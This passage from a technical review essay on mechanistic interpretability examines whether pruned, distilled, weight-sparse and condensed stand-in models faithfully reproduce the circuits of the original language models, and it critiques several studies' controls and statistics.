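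Duan also pruned both models until their perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit copies. Pruning and quantisation damaged mostly the same latents. Of the latents lost under at least one method, 86 per cent in Pythia and 79 per cent in Gemma were lost under both. A latent's maximum activation was the best single predictor of whether it survived, which suggests that any moderate disturbance obscures the weakest signals first.

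Borobia and colleagues removed single latents, drawn from the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the average changes were 0.695 and 0.696, and they concluded that a latent's survival does not predict its importance. The averages could also be this close because of a flaw in the comparison. To remove a latent, they replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that latent, then compared the result with the unmodified model's output. Every measured change therefore includes the effect of the SAE's entire reconstruction error, and this SAE left over a third of the variance unexplained. Using the output with the full reconstruction in place as the baseline would isolate the latent's own effect. Testing whether the pruned and unpruned models respond alike would also require comparing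 the same latent's effect in both.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

All these comparisons also depend on the inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed that a simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep, where the model has to close each bracket with the right type.

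The second layer's attention head finds the most recent bracket that is still open. To do so, it compares a vector for the current position, called a query, with a vector for each earlier position, called a key. The researchers simplified this head in three ways:

1. They kept only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most.
2. They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
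3. They forced the head to give all its attention to its highest-scoring position.

With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Clustering caused a similar gap. Forcing all the attention onto one position worked well on new patterns, but on deeper nesting the simplified model slightly outperformed the original. Someone who studied the simplified model instead would have overestimated how well the original generalises.

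The researchers' analysis suggests that the failures occurred because the simplification discarded weaker directions that the original also relies on at new depths. The strongest directions carried coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which is often enough for familiar sequences.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying a single head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement with the original model on such words to 75 per cent in Java and 61 per cent in an unfamiliar language. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java. They compared outputs and attention patterns, and simplified only one part of a model at a time.

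Later work on circuits gives another reason to test more than one kind of input. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares models in which every attention head has its own keys with models in which groups of heads share them. On three tasks, the circuits of models with shared keys were concentrated in one or two heads. In models with separate keys, circuits spread over tens to hundreds of heads, and the most important heads changed between easy and hard inputs. A proxy whose important heads match the original's on easy inputs could therefore differ from it on hard inputs. A small model may also be a poor proxy for a larger one if the two use different kinds of attention.

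The compression studies have not really addressed this warning. Duan measured latents on ordinary text, and Rabbi and colleagues used pictures from the same two tasks. Neither tested whether a compressed model that matches the original on those inputs also matches it on unfamiliar ones.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one

Finding circuits in large models is expensive, so it would help if researchers could find them in a small model and translate the result. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this with models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. Their method works as follows:

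1. Score every head and MLP in the small model by its importance for a task. This gives a list of scores *s*, with 528 entries for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters.
2. Multiply *s* by a matrix *W* to predict scores for the 700 heads and MLPs of the 3-billion-parameter model.
3. Convert each predicted score into a mask *m* between 0 and 1.
4. Run the larger model on a corrupted prompt, and set each component's activation to *m* · (its activation on the clean prompt) + (1 − *m*) · (its activation on the corrupted prompt).
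5. Adjust *W* so that the output comes close to the output on the clean prompt while the masks stay small.

To evaluate the predicted circuits, they kept different shares of the larger model's components and averaged how much of its performance was recovered. For predictions from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to the 3-billion-parameter one, the average over six tasks was 0.44, with *W* trained each time only on the other five tasks. A random *W* scored 0.25, and a standard attribution method applied directly to the larger model scored 0.38.

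Controls suggest that the method uses real information from the small model. Shuffling the small model's scores reduced performance on every task, although on one set of science questions performance was still 0.40 with the shuffled scores, compared with 0.47 with the real ones. Matching components by relative depth alone did no better than a random *W*. Comparisons like the one between GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 therefore call for caution, because layers at the same relative depth can be similar overall without having the same heads in the same places.

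Transfer was much worse for most other pairs of models. The table shows the results for multiple-choice questions. Its last column is (transferred − random) / (direct − random), calculated from the paper's scores, so that a random *W* counts as zero.

| Models | Random *W* | Best transferred circuit | Direct attribution | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
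| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report recovery as the transferred score divided by the direct score, which gives 28 to 33 per cent for Qwen. But a random *W* would get about 22 to 25 per cent on that measure, so almost nothing transferred. The success from 1B to 3B is partly due to a low baseline, since direct attribution scored only 0.47 on the 3-billion Llama model, less than half its score on any other target in the table.

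The test involves interventions only on the larger model. It shows that the predicted components are enough to restore some of the behaviour there, but it does not check whether matched heads in the two models have the same effects. The method also relies on information from the larger model, because training *W* requires many interventions on it. The researchers trained *W* on between about 31,000 and 65,000 examples for the transfer to unseen tasks. When they replaced *W* with a more flexible non-linear map, results improved on the training task and closely related tasks but got worse on unseen tasks, which resembles the overfitting of powerful alignment maps.

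### Training a student to share the teacher's mechanism

Ordinary distillation rewards a student only for matching the teacher's outputs. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) also rewarded the student for having activations similar to the teacher's in matched heads. The teacher was a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 or 3 billion. The tasks were to remember which object is in which box and to work out where a character in a story believes an object to be.

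Researchers had already described circuits for both tasks. The new training objective was

total loss = task loss + *λ* · sum over matched heads of (1 − CKA)

where *λ* sets how much the similarity counts. Only the heads in the student's circuit changed during this training, 11 to 15 per cent of all its heads.

To match the heads, the researchers disabled them one at a time and compared the effects on accuracy. They measured both models' losses from the student's normal accuracy *S*. If *S*ₕ is the student's accuracy without one of its heads and *T*ₕ is the teacher's accuracy without one of its own, the distance between the two heads is

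|(*S* − *S*ₕ) − (*S* − *T*ₕ)| = |*T*ₕ − *S*ₕ|

The student's normal accuracy cancels out, so the rule pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate, rather than heads that are equally important. On the box task, the smaller student started at 0.68 and the teacher at 0.85. The rule would therefore pair a student head that contributes nothing with a teacher head whose removal lowers the teacher's accuracy by 0.17, if there is one. Wadhwa and colleagues call the matching heuristic, and measuring each model's drop in accuracy from its own starting point might well improve it.

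The matching still worked much better than chance. The table gives accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter student.

| Training | Box task | Belief task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary distillation, all weights | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Circuit heads only, task loss | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Circuit heads only, CKA with random matches | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Circuit heads only, CKA with whole layers | 0.79 | 0.63 |
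| Circuit heads only, CKA with matched heads | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Better accuracy could come from a different mechanism, so Wadhwa and colleagues also examined the internals of the 1-billion-parameter student on the box task, using new prompts. The average CKA of matched heads had risen from 0.37 to 0.71, but the training had directly rewarded this similarity. More independent evidence came from three heads that should attend to the object in the requested box. Their attention to it rose from 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.44 after training on the task loss alone.

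They then tested the response to intervention with *path patching*, which changes only what one component passes to another along a chosen route. They measured how much each head in a matched student-teacher pair affected the answer. The rank correlation between the student's and teacher's effects was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on the task loss alone, and 0.55 after circuit distillation. The box task is therefore the most complete comparison among the studies here, with evidence at all three levels. The researchers did not report the same internal tests for the belief task, where accuracy also improved less.

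With a correlation of 0.55, many heads still have different roles in the two models. The method also needs a known circuit in the teacher and a weak version of the same ability in the student, so it cannot produce a proxy for discovering an unknown mechanism. It is more useful for making a small model that researchers already partly understand from studying the large one.

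## Sparser stand-ins tied to the original model

Two other methods tie a simpler network to the original without needing a previously described circuit. One trains a network with very few connections together with *bridges*, which are maps that translate between its activations and the original's. The other, *Circuit Condensation*, removes connections from the original in stages and trains a small add-on to keep the outputs the same. With either method, researchers no longer have to guess which layers or heads correspond, but the training itself may have created the match.

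### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary, or *dense*, language model, almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron reads from every *channel* (entry) of the residual stream vector. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used Python code to train models in which each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the share of weights they kept, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

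These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. At a fixed size, making a model sparser raises its loss but shrinks its circuits. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights lowers the loss and shrinks the circuits, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In the post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the special training a downside that the team accepts because it makes the circuits so clean.

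Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, then searched for the circuit behind each one. As in subnetwork probing, they trained on-off masks that trade task loss against circuit size, but the masks cover neurons, attention channels, and reads from and writes to the residual stream instead of single weights. A part that is switched off keeps its average value over the training text. For each task, they took the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. The sparse models' circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in dense models with the same overall loss.

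One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value a single one.

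The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could almost find the circuit by reading the weights. Most of the network is harder to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether descriptions of individual weights still held on new text. They did for roughly 15 and 10 per cent of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with about 1 per cent in a dense one.

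Small circuits can also misrepresent the sparse model they come from. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by Drori, replicates Gao and colleagues' main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect the model's computations. Gao and colleagues showed that disabling a circuit's parts in the otherwise intact model ruins its performance on the task, but they concede that their circuits fail a stricter test, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts instead of an average. Bridges address only whether the sparse model describes the dense one, so anyone who uses such a circuit to explain a dense model also has to show that the circuit describes the whole sparse model.

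### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues took a trained dense model with four layers and trained a sparse model, also with four layers, to go with it. Before every attention block and every MLP they placed a bridge, which consists of an encoder *f* from dense to sparse activations and a decoder *g* back again. Both are linear maps, except that the encoder also sets all but its largest outputs to zero. The training adds three terms to the sparse model's ordinary loss:

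- The translations should be accurate, so *f*(dense activations) should be close to the sparse activations, and *g*(sparse activations) close to the dense ones.
- If the dense model runs up to some block and the sparse model finishes from the translated activations, the output should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold if the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

With *L* blocks there are 2^*L* ways to mix the two models. The training covers only those that switch once.

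A researcher can then edit the dense model through the sparse one. For a chosen channel of the sparse model, let *a* be its activation on the actual prompt and *a*′ its activation on a prompt with the other answer. At each token, the edit is

new dense activations = old dense activations + *s* · *r* · (*a*′ − *a*) · *d*

where *d* is the direction that the decoder assigns to the channel, *r* corrects for a difference in scale between the models, and *s* is a strength from 0 to 1.

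In the first experiment, the prompt contained a string opened with a double quotation mark, and the researchers steered a channel that tracks the type of mark. Steering it towards the single mark steeply increased the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. The second experiment relied on Python syntax, in which "while True" needs a colon after it but "return True" ends the line. The researchers chose a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", gave the dense model "return True", and steered the channel towards its value for "while True". The probability of a colon rose, though less steeply.

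Gao and colleagues report no effect sizes in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They plot the probabilities on logarithmic axes, marked from 0.01 to 1 for the quotation mark and from 0.0001 to 1 for the colon. A rise from 1 to 10 per cent looks as steep on these axes as a rise from 10 to 100 per cent, so a steep curve does not necessarily mean that the model changed its preferred answer. In the caption, they claim only that the results are consistent with "at least partially successful editing". They also mark a level as "random" without explaining it. They chose both channels by hand and call all the work on bridges preliminary.

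### What a successful edit shows

Training kept the dense model's weights fixed and did not reward successful edits, so the experiments are a real test. They show that pushing the dense model's activations along a particular direction makes it act more as if the string had opened with a single quote.

Training the bridge could produce this result even if the two models close strings in different ways. The decoder learns to predict dense activations from sparse ones. If a sparse channel tracks the type of quotation mark, the best direction for that channel will probably be close to the average difference between the dense activations for the two types. A researcher could calculate that difference without a sparse model. Steering along it would probably work in any dense model that uses this information, whether or not the model has one neuron to find the mark and another to record its type.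 The edit is therefore evidence that the dense model represents the type of mark, but it provides little evidence about the circuit that uses it.

The best answer to this objection is that bridges compare the two models before every block, not just at the output. If either model could take over from the other at any depth, the two would have to pass through equivalent states in the same order. But Gao and colleagues do not report how well the mixed runs perform, and two blocks can turn the same input into the same output by different means. A more demanding experiment would carry over each part of the circuit to the dense model in turn. For example, changing the neuron that finds the opening mark should make the dense model attend less to that mark.

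Another result in the paper avoids this problem because it involves no bridge. The sparse model's circuit for nested lists averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, then closes two lists if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close only one. This happened in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability, which were linked to it only by similar training. Their shared weakness could still have a cause other than a shared circuit, such as a lack of long nested lists in the training data.

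*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a stand-in can match a model's behaviour while computing it differently. Cross-layer transcoders imitate a network's MLPs with sparse latents that can write to several later layers. In a small logical network with a known circuit, they replaced multi-step calculations with sums of one-step calculations. The explanation matched the network's behaviour but left out the intermediate steps. Bridges should make this error less likely, because the sparse model also has to match the original model's intermediate states.

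### Removing connections and repairing the model

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) keeps the original model's heads and MLPs in their original positions, as pruning does. It treats the model as a graph in which each connection carries one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small has 2,041 such connections. Each prompt has an altered version with a different correct answer, and a closed connection carries the activation from the altered prompt.

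The weights of the original stay frozen, but a *low-rank adapter* adds a small trainable correction to many of its weight matrices. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few parameters, between 0.9 and 1.9 per cent as many as the model in the cases Senthil Kumar measured. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Estimate from gradients how much closing each open connection would change the output.
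2. Close the weakest 30 per cent.
3. Train only the adapter, for up to 500 steps, so that the reduced model gives the same output probabilities as the original.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task stays within 5 percentage points of the full model's, and if perplexity on a mixed set of other texts rises by at most 5 per cent. Otherwise, undo it and try a cut half as large.

Senthil Kumar ran this on eight models and four tasks, three times each. The table lists the median number of connections left for four of the models.

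| Model | All connections | Mary sentence | Matching verb to subject | Induction | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2,041 | 58 | 453 | 160 | 144 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,993 | 18 | 263 | 104 | 519 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3,537 | 12 | 125 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 43,993 | 135 | 190 | 88 | 608 |

GPT-2's docstring circuit was right only 44 per cent of the time. In 30 of the 32 model-task combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one a standard search found in the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. These counts exclude the adapter and everything inside each head and MLP.

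Nineteen circuits were small enough for Senthil Kumar to test every subset of their connections. Eleven of them contained no smaller subset that still did the task. In the worst of the other eight, 3 of the 12 connections were enough.

### How closely the reduced model follows the original

The paper measures the difference in outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = sum over tokens of *p* · log(*p*/*q*)

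where *p* is the original model's probability for a token and *q* the reduced model's. It is zero if they agree exactly. The median over all 96 runs was 0.215. Since *e*^(−0.215) is about 0.81, the reduced model typically gave the tokens that the original favours about 81 per cent of their original probability. The two chose the same answer in a median of 96.5 per cent of test examples.

For the Mary sentence in GPT-2 small, the KL divergence was 0.056, compared with 0.50 for a circuit of equal accuracy from the unchanged model. This comparison favours condensation, because the adapter's training directly lowers the KL divergence and the other circuit was not trained.

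Senthil Kumar also tested whether the reduced model can predict the original's mistakes. The score is the probability that the reduced model is less sure of the right answer on an example the original gets wrong than on one it gets right, so guessing would score 0.5. Eleven combinations, all on verb agreement or induction, had enough mistakes and a suitable set of answers for this test.

| Circuit | Median score |
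|---|---|
| Condensed | 0.894 |
| From the unchanged model, cut to the same number of connections | 0.645 |
| From the unchanged model, at its full size | 0.981 |

The condensed circuit beat the unchanged model's circuit of equal size in 10 of the 11 cases, but the unchanged model's full-sized circuit beat the condensed one in all 11. Four of those full-sized circuits contain the entire model, so their perfect scores are uninformative. Circuits from the unchanged model often stop working when cut to the
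condensed circuit's size, so the equal-size circuit in the middle row is an easy baseline to beat. Predicting mistakes is also weak evidence about mechanisms, because a student trained to imitate a teacher's probabilities will learn to be unsure where the teacher is unsure, even if it computes those probabilities differently.

### Whether the adapter builds a new route

When Senthil Kumar ran the same procedure without training the adapter, the circuits were 7.4 times as large on average. The paper presents this as evidence that the gain comes from reshaping the model rather than from a better search. It also means the search could not find working circuits this small in the original model. Training created them, either by concentrating an existing mechanism or by building another one.

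Results from a comparison method in the paper increase this worry. The method trained the adapter and the choice of connections together, without the gradual cuts. It found no acceptable circuit for most combinations, but for the Mary sentence in GPT-2 small it found one with 5 connections that met the same limits on accuracy and perplexity. The published circuit has 26 heads that work in several stages, and 5 connections can hardly include them all. The adapter probably made a shorter route work, and those limits did not prevent it.

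Senthil Kumar gives several answers to the objection. One is that the adapter learns to match the original model's probabilities rather than the right answers, because training on those could teach it the task again through any connections that remained. Senthil Kumar acknowledges that this constrains only the outputs.

Another answer is that the condensed circuits use connections that already mattered in the original model. A circuit found there by the standard search contained a median of 100 per cent of the condensed circuit's connections, compared with 8 per cent expected by chance. Some of this overlap follows from the method, because the first round closes the connections that rank lowest in the original. But later rounds rank the connections again after training, so the method did not guarantee so much overlap. Senthil Kumar adds that connections in the same place may function differently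 once the weights have changed.

Several controls test whether the adapter could have worked with any set of connections. With every connection closed, accuracy fell to chance or below, but no adapter could have prevented this, since the output then depends only on the altered prompt. Random sets of connections, with up to 2,000 steps of training, never matched the condensed circuits. This is unsurprising for the smallest circuits, because a random handful of connections will rarely form an unbroken path from the names to the output. Sets of more than 200 connections should contain many such paths, yet their median accuracy was only 0.48, compared with 0.97 for the condensed circuits. This is the best evidence that the adapter cannot make just any set of connections work, but it might still succeed with other well-chosen heads. Senthil Kumar swapped the heads that feed the output for others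 in the same layers, which reduced 30 of 32 circuits to chance accuracy or below, but apparently did not retrain the adapter afterwards.

The most direct check used the known circuit for the Mary sentence. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues named. It kept the three name movers but lost some of their backups and the previous token heads. Senthil Kumar ran interchange interventions on the S-inhibition heads' output to the name movers. The answer changed as the published procedure predicts in 93.0 per cent of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5 per cent in the circuit from the unchanged model, and 64.5 per cent in the full original model.

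The condensed circuit therefore follows the published procedure more closely than GPT-2 small does. This makes it easier to understand but counts against treating it as a copy of the original, because a copy should have responded to the swap in the same way. Closing other routes probably explains part of the gap. In one run, the circuit from the unchanged model still worked when shrunk to the condensed circuit's size, scoring 84.5 per cent.

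### The missing random-weight controls

Neither paper reports a control in which the original model has random weights, and no later study appears to have run one. Senthil Kumar randomised the ranking, the set of connections and the heads used in the intervention, but always kept the trained weights. Flexible alignment maps have matched algorithms to random networks almost perfectly, so a sparse stand-in might also match a random original. A bridge has less freedom than those maps because it is nearly linear, but training also adjusts the sparse model's weights to fit the dense model.

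For bridges, a researcher could re-randomise the dense model and train a new sparse model and bridges to match it. A random model does not close strings correctly, so the probability of the right mark would be the wrong measure. The edit should instead be compared with what happens when the prompt really contains the other mark:

share of the effect = (change in output from the edit) / (change in output from the other prompt)

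Random layers pass on each token's vector, so an edit could well achieve a substantial share of the effect in a random model too. If it did, successful edits would not be evidence of a learned mechanism. An easier control would keep the trained dense model and push its activations equally far in random directions, to test whether the bridge's direction has more effect than a random one. Comparing the bridge with the average difference between the two types of prompt would show whether the sparse model adds anything.

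Circuit Condensation needs a different control. A random model performs at chance, so almost any cut would leave its accuracy within 5 points of where it started, and the procedure would accept nearly all of them. A better control would keep the trained model as the teacher, re-randomise the weights beneath the adapter, and train the adapter through the condensed circuit's connections for the same number of steps. If the outputs again came close to the teacher's, the adapter could have built the mechanism by itself. This may be possible even for such a small adapter, since Zhong and Andreas got random transformers to add numbers by training only the embeddings and the unembedding.

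If the adapter failed on random weights, the condensed circuit would depend on something the original had learned, but it could still use it in a new way. A researcher could test for this by disabling each of the 24 heads for the Mary sentence in both the original and the condensed GPT-2 small and comparing the effects. This would need no bridge or further training, since every head is in the same place in both models.
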